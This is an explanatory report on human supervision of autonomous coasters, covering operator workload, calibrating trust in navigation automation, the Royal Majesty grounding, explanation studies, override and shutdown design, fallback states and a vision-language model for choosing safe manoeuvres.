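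Besides saving money, giving one operator several ships might keep them more alert, since a single ship in open water may need nothing from them for hours. But in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, boredom hardly affected performance, while supervising three vessels reduced it. Adding ships to keep an operator busy therefore seems to do more harm than good, at least over half an hour.

Suppose an operator checks six ships in turn, spending 10 minutes on each. Each ship then goes unwatched for 50 minutes at a time, so an anomaly that raises no alert can go unseen for that long. One time in six, the anomaly begins while the operator is watching that ship and, optimistically, the operator notices it at once. Otherwise the delay is between zero and 50 minutes, or 25 on average. The overall average is five-sixths of 25, or about 21 minutes.

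If an operator watches *n* ships in turn for *t* minutes each, the longest delay is (*n* − 1)*t* and the average is (*n* − 1)²*t*/(2*n*). The table shows some examples.

| Ships | Time on each ship | Longest delay | Average delay | Distance sailed in the average delay, at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.5 nautical miles |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 1.3 nautical miles |
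| 6 | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 21 minutes | 4.2 nautical miles |
| 6 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 0.4 nautical miles |

All of these averages exceed the 60-second window from the experiment. Faster rounds help a lot, but only if one minute is enough to understand what a ship is doing. The operator can also miss an anomaly entirely. For example, the operator will miss a 20-minute detour if the ship leaves its course in the first 30 minutes of the 50-minute gap and then returns. With a 60-minute round, the chance of this is 50%.

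Alerts would help an operator supervising several ships by directing them to the right one. If alerts immediately reveal nine anomalies out of ten, the average delay falls to about two minutes. But the tenth still goes unseen for 21 minutes on average, and it is likely to be something the designers didn't foresee. Dealing with unforeseen problems is a large part of the reason for having an operator.

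An operator watching several ships may also get alerts from more than one at once. Suppose each ship needs the operator's full attention 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With three ships, at least two need it at once 0.7 percent of the time, or about three and a half minutes in an eight-hour watch. With six ships, this rises more than fourfold, to 3.3 percent, or about 16 minutes. The actual overlap would probably be greater, because fog or a failed link can affect several ships at the same time.

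These figures support one operator per ship in harbours and narrow channels, where there may be less than a minute to act. In open water, where there are often many minutes, supervising several ships is easier to defend, provided that the ships have a mismatch alert and a second operator is free to help. Before one ship reaches port, colleagues could take over the operator's other ships. Each transfer takes time because IMO wants remote operators to establish situational awareness before they assume responsibility for a watch. If each transfer takes three minutes, a relief operator taking over six ships needs 18 minutes.

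A supervisor can use a simulator to test whether one operator can watch a proposed number of ships. In each drill, one ship changes course slightly, without an alert and at a time the operator doesn't expect, and the supervisor measures how long the operator takes to gain control. After several drills, the supervisor should compare the slowest result, rather than the average, with the shortest time available for taking over anywhere on the route.

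## Judging how far to trust the system

A drill can show how fast an operator takes over, but on a real watch the operator first has to decide that the system is wrong. That decision depends largely on how far the operator trusts the system.

An operator's trust is calibrated when they rely on the system only as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. An over-reliant operator leaves the system alone when it is likely to be wrong, and an under-reliant one takes over when it would have acted correctly. Suppose the coaster's navigation system correctly handles 99 of 100 encounters with large ships, but only 80 of 100 with small fishing boats. An operator who expects it to handle about 95 in 100 correctly everywhere may be close to the true average, but relies on it too much near fishing boats.

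Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, in which people rate statements such as "the system is reliable". Reliance is how people act, including how often they accept a proposal, check the radar themselves or override the system. Trust and reliance can differ, since an operator with six ships to watch may distrust the software and still leave it alone for lack of time. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* therefore combines trust questionnaires with measures of behaviour and performance. A supervisor who can collect only one of these should choose behaviour, because what the operator does affects how the ship is steered.

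Operators can also rely on a system too little, though this gets less attention than over-reliance. Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021) ran a simplified collision-avoidance task with a decision aid that was right 87% of the time, following up an earlier finding that people tended not to comply with the aid when it contradicted the procedure they knew. Mariners learn the collision regulations thoroughly, so they might also resist a correct but unusual manoeuvre.

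### Two operators and 200 encounters

Suppose two operators each supervise the same 200 simulated encounters, and the system makes a wrong decision in 10 of them. Operator A intervenes in 9 of those 10 and in 19 of the other 190. Operator B intervenes in 4 of the 10 and in 2 of the 190.

The hit rate is the share of the system's errors in which the operator intervenes. The false-alarm rate is the share of the system's correct decisions in which the operator intervenes.

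| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False-alarm rate | 19 of 190 (10%) | 2 of 190 (1.1%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2.6 | about 2.1 |
| Encounters judged correctly | 180 of 200 (90%) | 192 of 200 (96%) |

Sensitivity measures how well an operator tells errors from correct decisions, however readily the operator intervenes. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each encounter arouses some amount of suspicion. The amount is higher on average when the system is wrong, but the two ranges overlap, and the operator intervenes when suspicion passes a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

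d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For A, this is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. For B, it is −0.25 − (−2.31), or about 2.1. An operator who guessed would score zero.

So B is only somewhat worse than A at recognizing errors, and misses so many mainly because of a high threshold. If B kept the same sensitivity but intervened as readily as A, with the threshold halfway between the two averages, B would catch eight or nine of the 10 errors and intervene unnecessarily about 29 times. The supervisor may therefore only need to tell B that nobody will complain about an unnecessary override, whereas an operator with low sensitivity needs better displays or more training.

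The overall scores in the last row of the table are misleading. B has the better score, but an operator who did not intervene in any of the 200 encounters would score 95%. When errors are rare, the percentage of correct judgements is a poor measure of how well an operator supervises the system.

A's 19 unnecessary interventions also have drawbacks. Each takes time, and taking over halfway through a correct turn can confuse the other ship. If A is watching several ships, the rest go unattended in the meantime. But B misses five more errors than A, and A makes 17 more unnecessary interventions than B, so A is the better supervisor if a missed error is more than 3.4 times as harmful as an unnecessary intervention. That is surely the case near a shoal or in dense traffic. B's restraint is easier to defend in empty water, where a missed error may mean only a detour.

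Ten errors is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for A's hit rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%, and B's from 12% to 74%, so a supervisor should hesitate to rank the two on this test alone. Real voyages produce errors too slowly to provide a larger sample, so it has to come from simulator sessions with planted errors, although operators probably catch a larger share of errors there than they would at sea.

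### What a clean record proves

Operators and companies often trust a system because it has run without failures. There is a simple way to work out how much trust such a record justifies.

Suppose the system fails in each encounter with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is down to 5%:

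(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the coaster would need 30,000 encounters without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten a day.

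The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. If the operator overrides the system early, nobody finds out whether its manoeuvre would have worked, so the encounter shouldn't count as a success. Meeting the same ferry 300 times on the same crossing also doesn't amount to 300 independent trials.

A software update weakens the inference because the clean encounters happened under the old version. Strictly, *n* goes back to zero. That discards too much evidence if the update only changed the colour of a button, but it is about right if the update changed how the system tracks or avoids other ships. A company can recover some of the evidence by running recorded encounters through the new version, although the recordings can't show how the other ships would have responded to a different manoeuvre.

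A system's failure rate can rise when it moves to new waters, even if its software stays the same. Suppose it fails in 0.1% of encounters with large ships and 5% of those with fishing boats. On a route where one encounter in 100 involves a fishing boat, it fails about 0.15% of the time overall, and a run of 300 encounters without a failure is more likely than not. If the ship then moves to a route where 40 encounters in 100 involve fishing boats, the failure rate rises to about 2%, and an operator who had seen no failures on the first route could expect about six in the next 300 encounters.

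### The Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the night of 10 June 1995, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The ship had been in service for about three years and was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces the ship's navigation error to a GPS antenna cable that disconnected about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, speed and compass heading, and so ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid,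 but the autopilot's software could not recognize the mark, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimated position. Over the next day and a half, the wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot.

The bridge had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm stayed silent. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master had told them to, but they copied the coordinates from the same receiver. When the master checked the chart and the map on the radar screen, both showed the ship on its intended track.

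Other equipment could have revealed the error. A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, showed the right position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning at its usual setting of 3 metres, but it was set to 0. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar when and where he expected one, but it was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes.

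On the next watch, the second officer did not see the following buoy. He told the master that he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that are not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

NTSB put the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the company's training, the design of the bridge system, the procedures for using it and the second officer's failure to respond to the warning signs. This seems fair, because the officers' trust was reasonable while the GPS receiver was working normally and was accurate to within 100 metres, but badly misplaced once it had switched to dead reckoning, which they had not noticed. Their past experience couldn't help much either, because someone had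 moved the antenna four months before the grounding and left its cable where people could trip over it, although NTSB could not establish what broke the connection.

To judge a check on the system, a supervisor can ask whether it uses different inputs from the system itself. On the coaster, the navigation system, the remote operator's chart and the mismatch alert may all take their position from one satellite receiver. If so, they will agree even when the position is wrong. A radar range to a fixed landmark, or a comparison of the measured depth with the chart, would be an independent check.

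### What seafarers say about an AI assistant

Seafarers today are well aware of over-reliance. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), Jirak and colleagues surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and mid-April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

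The participants looked at still images of two collision-avoidance situations, one clear and one with several ships, a fishing boat and a buoy close together. They assessed each situation themselves, then saw a recommendation from a "maritime assistant", with scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it. After each situation they filled in a trust questionnaire.

Participants generally disagreed with negative statements about the assistant, such as that it was deceptive, and were neutral about positive ones. Trust did not differ significantly between the clear and crowded situations, or by age or sea experience. Most participants said that seeing the assistant had not changed what they intended to do.

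In their written comments, participants valued the assistant for aiding awareness and giving young officers confidence. Several also feared that officers would rely on it too much. One wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Others worried about faulty sensors and GPS interference.

These results describe attitudes and can't show whether anyone's trust matched the system's reliability. The assistant's recommendations were always correct, so participants had no errors to catch. Their own decisions also generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds. Jirak and colleagues acknowledge that still images may have been too unrealistic and that the small final sample limits how far the findings generalize. Because 100 people dropped out, those who finished may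 also have been unusually interested in the technology. Some groups had as few as ten people, so the lack of a significant age difference is weak evidence that none exists.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Many designers hope to calibrate trust by showing operators why the system chose a manoeuvre. In terms of the two operators above, a good explanation would raise sensitivity, so that people catch more errors without more false alarms. But an explanation might just reassure people and raise their threshold for intervening. They would then interrupt fewer correct manoeuvres but miss more errors.

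There is fairly good evidence that explanations help people understand the system. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on displays that reveal a system's inner workings. The displays generally improved awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The results varied by task, though. About half the experiments were military, and none came from shipping.

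In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations with four levels of information about an automatic collision-avoidance system. More information improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. It also offset the effect of complex traffic on their understanding of the system's reasoning. But when the display included that reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do, and the paper advises care in time-critical applications. An operator with a minute to act may do better with a display that shows only the system's intended track.

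Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, a simulator study with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred displays that helped them anticipate what would happen next, but the extra information did not improve every level of awareness, and participants tended toward passive decision-making. This is worrying because a more informative display is of little use if it makes people less inclined to act.

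Experiments outside navigation also give reason for caution. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports on three plant operation experiments, which found that transparency helped people when the automation controlled individual components but found no such benefit when it took over whole procedures. A navigation system that plans and carries out its own manoeuvres seems closer to procedure-level automation.

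None of this settles whether people get better at accepting good manoeuvres and rejecting bad ones. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* examined this directly with four experienced officers. Its software scores each possible manoeuvre by adding up penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaking the collision regulations and leaving the planned course. To explain a choice, it compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, finds the penalty on which the chosen one has the biggest advantage and describes that advantage in a short sentence, for example that the turn passes farther from the other ship than the original route would.

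The officers found the comparisons useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject its proposals. They also reported a higher workload. One ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the drawn track was enough. When two ships approached head-on, three of the four officers rejected the system's proposal, wanting to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that departed from the regulations. The paper acknowledges that the favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty, and leaves whether decisions improve to further work.

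The method is also biased, because the software selects its explanation only from the points on which the system's choice is better. The operator never sees the best argument for the alternative. The explanation also depends on the system's picture of the traffic, which the experiment assumed to be perfect. If the coaster turned to avoid a false radar echo, the software would explain that the turn keeps a safe distance from another ship. This explanation would be clear and persuasive but useless, because the other ship doesn't exist. An operator could catch the error by checking the camera or the raw radar picture, but is unlikely to catch it by reading the explanation more carefully.

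Two experiments measured how people used advice in a simplified collision-avoidance task. In *When Transparency Fails* (2022), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg sometimes displayed a confidence rating next to the recommendations of an imperfect but highly reliable aid. People who followed the aid passed other ships at safer distances, but the confidence rating did not increase compliance or safety. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), the same researchers told participants before the task which factors the aid took into account, and compliance rose and performance improved.

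Even the second result doesn't prove that people became better judges of the aid. If an aid is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to improve their average results, even if they also follow it when they should refuse. To distinguish better judgment from more frequent compliance, researchers would have to report hit rates and false-alarm rates separately for right and wrong advice.

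For now, the best time to explain the system is probably before the watch, when operators have time to learn what it considers and what it cannot detect. During the watch, they should be able to call up the reasons for a manoeuvre on the display. A company can test whether its explanations work by planting some system errors in simulator sessions, running the sessions with and without explanations, and comparing how well operators tell the errors from correct decisions. Asking operators whether they liked the display would not show whether the explanations helped them do this.

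### How trust falls and recovers

Trust changes even within a single encounter. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 people with varying maritime experience watched an autonomous ship as another vessel approached from starboard. Their trust built up gradually during routine sailing, fell sharply while the system chose and carried out its avoiding manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. Trust was higher when the manoeuvre followed the regulations and came neither very early nor at the last moment.

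The experiment measured five aspects of trust. Four of them formed a single factor, the competence of the system, while the fifth, a sense of safety, was separate. So a person can feel less safe as another ship gets closer without judging the software to be less competent. If a supervisor asks "do you trust it?" just after a close encounter, the answer could be about either safety or competence.

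Song and colleagues studied avoidance manoeuvres that the participants could expect, not malfunctions. Their results suggest that trust is easy to lose and slow to return in full, but they don't show how long operators stay wary after a turn that nobody can explain, or what restores their confidence. There seems to be very little maritime evidence on either question.

A system's record of encounters without failure can help operators judge how much a failure should change their trust. After 300 encounters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If the next encounter brings the first failure, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and it takes roughly 170 more clean encounters to bring it back to 1%. That increase alone doesn't justify abandoning the system, though it probably warrants more than a week of extra caution.

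But these numbers don't distinguish between kinds of encounter, and a failure often shows how the system handles a particular situation. If the coaster makes an unexplained turn near a group of fishing boats, trust in how it handles fishing boats should fall most, and trust in how it handles a lone tanker in clear weather perhaps hardly at all. For the time being, the company can have the system propose a manoeuvre near fishing boats and wait for approval, provided that someone is there to answer. A good outcome shouldn't restore trust by itself, since a wrong turn in empty water usually does no harm.

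The supervisor can also compare how often operators overrode the system before and after the failure. If they now interrupt many more correct manoeuvres without catching more errors, the scare has only made them more willing to override, and they need to learn which conditions the failure affects. That is hard to teach until someone has found the cause. The decision to return the system to service also depends on finding it.

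## Overriding the system and shutting it down

An operator who decides the system is wrong can do anything from changing a waypoint to locking the engine so nobody can start it. A more forceful step isn't always safer, because it also disables something the ship may need a minute later.

### Six steps, from a new plan to a locked engine

"Shutting down the ship" could mean any of the last four steps below, so an order should name the part to switch off. Operators don't have to go through the steps in sequence. For example, if someone falls into the water near the propeller, the operator should stop propulsion at once.

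| Step | What stops | What stays live | How the operator confirms it | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the plan | The old route or speed | Everything, including collision avoidance | The display shows the new route and the ship follows it | A mistake in the new plan, or delay while the master approves it |
| Take manual control | The navigation system's authority over rudder and speed | Its sensors, calculations and alerts | The mode display changes and the rudder follows a small test order | The operator now has to avoid other ships unaided |
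| Disengage autonomy | The system's decisions, and possibly its warnings | Steering gear, engine and other automatic systems | The mode display shows the system off and no planned manoeuvre appears | Nobody notices a hazard that the system would have caught |
| Block commands | Orders from one source, such as the remote operations centre | The machinery, which may keep following its last order | A harmless test order from that source has no effect | Locking out someone who could have helped |
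| Stop propulsion | Engine power to the propeller | Electricity, steering gear and side thrusters | Measured shaft power falls to zero | A ship adrift, with a rudder that soon has little effect |
| Isolate the machinery | Any means of starting it | All other machinery | A trial start fails from every control location | No engine in an emergency |

An override or shutdown only works if it acts between the fault and the rudder or propeller. For example, a coaster may turn to starboard without anyone knowing why. If the rudder display shows that the steering gear is following an order, taking manual control or blocking the source of the order will end the turn. If the fault is in the steering gear, switching off the navigation system won't stop the turn, and the crew have to steer from the local panel, change to another steering pump or, if neither works, slow down or stop.

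The operator steers under both manual control and disengagement, so the two look alike from the desk, but under manual control the navigation system keeps running and could take over again. Manual control is useful if the operator only wants to correct one turn, but it is a poor choice if the system itself may be faulty. The company should ensure that the system can resume steering only after a deliberate action by the operator.

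If the steering gear holds its last ordered angle, blocking the system's commands in the middle of a turn makes the ship circle. The operator should therefore have another way to centre the rudder before blocking any commands.

Stopping propulsion seems the most cautious choice to many people, but in a channel it may be the worst. With a cross-current of half a knot, a ship adrift in the middle of a channel 200 metres wide reaches the edge in about six and a half minutes. Slowing to the lowest speed at which the rudder still works is often better. (The next section explains why a ship can keep moving after its propulsion stops.)

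### Simple, immediate and independent

The IMO asks for a means of override that is simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls and quick enough for someone to take control immediately. Independence and speed take some work to check.

A separate button, wired to a switch between the navigation computer and the steering gear, would still work if the computer froze. A button on the navigation system's own touchscreen would freeze with the computer, so it isn't independent. Where the bridge can control the engine, SOLAS similarly requires an emergency stop there that is independent of the bridge's control system.

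Sharing parts with the navigation system can make an override much less reliable. Suppose the navigation system fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the override fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, they coincide about once in 100,000 hours. If one in ten of the navigation system's failures instead comes from a shared power supply that also disables the override, they coincide about once in 9,200 hours, or nearly 11 times as often. A supervisor should therefore ask for a list of everything the two share, including power supplies, network switches and computers. Both will share the steering gear, so an override cannot free a stuck rudder.

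"Immediately" is also less clear than it sounds. The five-metre research ferry in *Foundation models on the bridge* has a joystick override that blends the two sets of orders:

combined order = (1 − α) × system's order + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's order

Here α climbs from 0 to 1 over a set transition time once the operator moves the joystick. The blend avoids a sudden jolt, and the operator's order counts for at least half its value from the start. But the system's order initially counts in full, so the operator doesn't gain control immediately. If the system orders full ahead and the operator full astern, the combined order starts at half ahead and doesn't reach zero until a third of the way through the transition. If the operator then leaves the joystick alone for long enough, control gradually returns to the system. The designers wanted this in case the signal dropped during a takeover,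 and it may suit a small ferry. On the coaster, an operator who let go of the controls to make a phone call could find the navigation system steering again.

### One location in control

*Foundation models on the bridge* quotes a 2024 draft of the MASS Code that called for navigation automation to be "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted text instead calls for override from the locations where navigation can be controlled. If control of the coaster lies ashore and the officer on the bridge sees the ship turning towards a shoal, the officer has to obtain control before steering, because control should never be in two places at once.

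IMO expects control to be transferable even when the control location has failed, without any loss of control during the transfer, so the bridge must be able to take control without waiting for the remote operations centre to release it. One button should both move control to the bridge and override the navigation system. Transferring control from the bridge to the centre is harder, because the centre needs a way to take over if the officer on the bridge collapses but shouldn't be able to take control from an officer in the middle of a manoeuvre. A company could allow the centre to take over after calls to the bridge and the master go unanswered.

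In an orderly transfer of control, the new location first receives the current orders and traffic picture, then sets its own controls to match the orders. Otherwise, taking over with the bridge lever at "stop" while the ship is making 10 knots would cut the engine. Once the controls match, the ship's equipment switches to the new location, and the displays on board and ashore show the change.

The equipment on board should check which orders are valid, because the display ashore may be out of date. One way to do this is to number each transfer of control and mark orders with that number. If the bridge takes over under number 8, the steering gear rejects any order marked 7, even if the shore centre's screen still shows the centre in control.

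The system also has to authenticate the source of every order, including an override. Otherwise anyone who gets into the ship's network could use the override to stop the engine. But an expired password can lock out an authorized operator when the override is needed. Operators can guard against this by sending a harmless test message through the override at the start of each watch. Locked doors can protect the physical controls on board in place of authentication.

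If an intruder may have got into the centre, authentication is little help, since the intruder's orders can look genuine. For this case, IMO wants a separate mechanism that isolates the centre and shuts down its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or people at another location, possibly on board, take over. The centre should regain contact only after someone has validated its security. The crew need to be able to use this mechanism without the centre's help, because the centre's staff may not yet know about the intrusion.

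### Isolating machinery before people work on it

Suppose the coaster's engineer wants to clear a rope from the side thruster. The remote operator sets the thruster to "off" on the screen and promises not to touch it. A colleague at the next desk, an automatic docking function or a restart of the control computer could still start the thruster while the engineer is working on it.

IMO's rule against starting machinery while authorised people on board are operating or servicing it also calls for safe reactivation afterwards. The Code's maintenance chapter adds that people should be able to isolate a system safely and verify the isolation before they start. For the thruster, the engineer could proceed like this:

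1. Tell the master and the remote operator, and agree that the ship can do without the thruster.
2. Stop it, open the breaker that supplies its motor, and lock the breaker with a padlock whose only key stays in the engineer's pocket.
3. Release any stored energy, such as hydraulic pressure.
4. Ask each control location to try to start the thruster, and check that nothing happens.
5. After the work, count the people and tools, remove the lock, and have someone watch the first start.

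The fourth step is easy to skip, but it is the step that reveals a padlock on the wrong breaker. The remote display should also show the thruster as isolated, so that the navigation system doesn't plan a docking that depends on that thruster.

Read literally, the rule does not protect a diver working on the propeller, who is not on board and may not be operating or servicing anything. Companies should extend it to everyone within reach of the machinery. Isolating the main engine leaves the ship unable to move, so the crew should first moor or anchor the ship and know how long it would take to get the engine running again.

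### What classification societies add

DNV launched its notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships in January 2025 (The Mover, *DNV launches class notations for autonomous shipping*, 2025). Riviera's *DNV launches autonomous shipping class notations* lists their four categories: remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. The ships can be controlled from on board, from off the ship or from both.

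DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains that under supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for an acknowledgement, while an operator sees its intentions in real time and can stop or override it when necessary. Under full autonomy, operators intervene only in exceptional circumstances. That could mean they will rarely need to intervene or will rarely be able to. Only the first meaning fits the MASS Code, under which the people responsible should always be able to take over. An owner who wants the "full autonomy" label should get DNV to confirm which meaning applies.

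DNV bases the notations on its guideline CG-0264, which Riviera describes as a deliberately flexible combination of risk assessment and functional requirements. The guideline builds on an IMO circular about approving alternative designs, which the MASS Code's approval process also follows. This should make it easier to use one set of evidence for both the notations and approval under the Code. But a flexible, risk-based rule leaves the company and the classification society to settle more of the override's required performance case by case.

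Classification societies have no common standard for override and shutdown. IACS calls the absence of clear requirements the primary obstacle to autonomous ships. In 2017 it found that 191 of its own resolutions require a person on board. It is now drafting recommendations on risk assessment and on communications, neither specifically about override or shutdown. Two societies could therefore accept quite different override arrangements for sister ships, so a supervisor will learn more from the record of a ship's override tests than from its class notation.

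### When the override cannot reach the ship

If a remote operator presses the override and nothing changes on the screen, the order may not have reached the ship, or it may have arrived and only the confirmation was lost. Waiting will not show the operator which happened, and pressing the button again may not help.

To make overrides safer, the display should show an order as unconfirmed until a measured value, such as the rudder angle, has changed. Every order should also expire, perhaps after a few seconds. Otherwise an order to stop could sit in a queue and take effect ten minutes later, when the crew have regained control of the ship and are steering through a channel.

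The company can also make a failed override less likely. IMO asks for connectivity that keeps its capacity after any single failure, and for a scheme that gives important data priority when capacity shrinks. Override orders should have the highest priority, well above camera video. A second satellite service helps if it has its own antenna and power supply. On the coaster, the operator can also call the bridge by radio or telephone if someone is there to answer.

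If every communication route fails, the remote operator can no longer override the system, so the ship itself has to respond to the loss of signal from shore. The company has to choose how long the signal can be lost before the ship enters a fallback state. Suppose the coaster's link drops for about five seconds 20 times a day and for more than a minute once a week. With a three-second limit, the ship enters the fallback state about 20 times a day, and operators will soon stop taking the alert seriously. With a 30-second limit, it does so about once a week, but sails 150 metres at 10 knots before reacting. A company could use the shorter limit in narrow waters and the longer one at sea.

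When the link to the control centre comes back, the ship should discard old orders, send its current status and stay in its fallback state until someone accepts control. It should not hand control back to the centre automatically, because the operator's information is out of date and the master may have taken over.

### Choosing a fallback state

A good fallback state depends on where the ship is. If the coaster loses its link in open water, it might continue slowly along the approved route with collision avoidance running. In a narrow channel, it might continue to a waiting area at the far end, because stopping earlier would block the channel or put the ship aground. In a bay of suitable depth, it might anchor. IMO says anchoring arrangements should work autonomously or remotely in fallback states. Alongside a quay, it should cut power to its propeller and thrusters and rely on its mooring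 lines.

The company can compare fallback actions by checking whether each one depends on the equipment that has failed. Steaming slowly under software control is a reasonable response to a lost communications link, but it is useless if the navigation computer has failed. Holding position on thrusters needs electrical power. Dropping an anchor may need little more than releasing a brake, but the anchor won't hold the ship in 300 metres of water.

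Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Holding position and slow steaming aren't independent if both rely on the same generator. The record attached to the ship's certificate has a table for the entry conditions and response in each fallback state, and it should also give the order in which the ship tries them. A supervisor can check the table by assuming the loss of one component at a time: the link, the main power supply, the satellite receiver, or the navigation computer. If any single loss leaves part of the route without a workable fallback state, the table is incomplete.

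The company then has to test the fallback responses. The test plan under IMO's approval process covers wrong and unexpected inputs, odd timing, and the ship's reaction to faults. Some testing may take place in simulation, but simulation should not replace full-scale tests.

### Can an AI model choose a safe manoeuvre while the operator takes over?

A fixed fallback response, such as holding position, takes no account of what a scene means, so it may be right near a diver but wrong near a burning boat. The system in *Foundation models on the bridge* tries to take that meaning into account by using a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text.

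After an alert, the system takes one camera image and marks which parts are water. It draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with some clearance, numbers them on the image, and has the model choose one or hold position. The ferry follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model doesn't answer in time or gives an invalid answer, the ferry holds position. The model can choose only from paths that have already been checked, so it cannot create its own route across a pier.

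The researchers tested models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used image-editing software to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it.

| Method | Acceptable choices (95% interval) | Choices among the raters' best options |
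|---|---|---|
| Best model, majority of three answers | 68% (52–80%) | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% (31–60%) | 38% |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% (35–65%) | 13% |

The model did better than the simple rules, but the intervals overlap, and it still chose something unacceptable in about a third of the scenes. It typically took 16 seconds to answer. Models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path. Another AI model scored the descriptions out of 1, giving 0.83 to a fast model that took under six seconds and 0.87 to a slower one that took 59. The coaster would cover about 30 metres in the shorter time and 300 in the longer, so the 0.04-point gain is small for the added delay. Most of the poor descriptions came from scenes with a diver's flag or a person in the water, which the models sometimes mistook for buoys.

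In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, after one minute the model's choices had moved the ferry 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average, while keeping course had moved it 4.3 metres closer. Individual results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther, so a few large gains in distance account for much of the average.

The full chain also worked in five runs on the water, with a delay of about 30 seconds. But the researchers raised the alerts by hand, so these runs did not test whether the system would have noticed the hazard. They tested an automatic alert separately on still images, and it caught all ten artificial anomalies, though an alert that usually misses a quarter of anomalies could also catch ten out of ten by chance. It also raised false alarms on about 4 of 100 normal images. At one image every second or two, that would mean a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds if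 the images were independent. Successive images look much alike, so the actual rate would differ, but the threshold clearly needs more work.

The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well be faster and more accurate. The internet connection and the default action are bigger obstacles to using the method on the coaster. The researchers reached the models over the internet, so a lost link would cut off both the model and the operator unless the ship carried its own model. The research ferry can hold position by default because it has four steerable thrusters, but an ordinary coaster would struggle to do so in a current. Its designers would have to find another default for each stretch of the route.

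### An acceptance test for a shutdown

IMO does not define "immediately" in seconds, so the company has to set its own limits and agree them with the administration. It can work these out from the route. In the earlier example of a ship heading for a shoal, there were 57 seconds to notice the problem and get an order to the rudder. If the slowest operator in the drills needed 40 seconds to notice and decide, 17 seconds would remain for the equipment to respond. A 10-second limit for the rudder to respond would leave a margin of 7 seconds.

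The test covers shutting down the navigation system and stopping propulsion, while the steering gear and electrical power stay on. It takes place in open water with at least two miles clear all round. People stand by on the bridge and at the local controls, and nobody is working on the machinery.

1. The testers synchronise all clocks and point a camera at the rudder and shaft-power indicators on board, so that the timings don't depend only on the ship's own logs.
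2. The navigation system begins a 30-degree turn at 6 knots. This gives it a live order that the shutdown has to defeat.
3. At a signal, a regular remote operator, rather than the supplier's engineer, shuts down the navigation system, orders the rudder amidships and stops propulsion.
4. The testers make the navigation system send new rudder and speed orders, and check that the ship rejects them.
5. They watch for 15 minutes to see whether anything restarts, then return the system to service by the normal procedure.

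They then repeat the test with a failed link and with two different failed controllers. The limits and results here are invented, and all times start at the relevant button press or failure.

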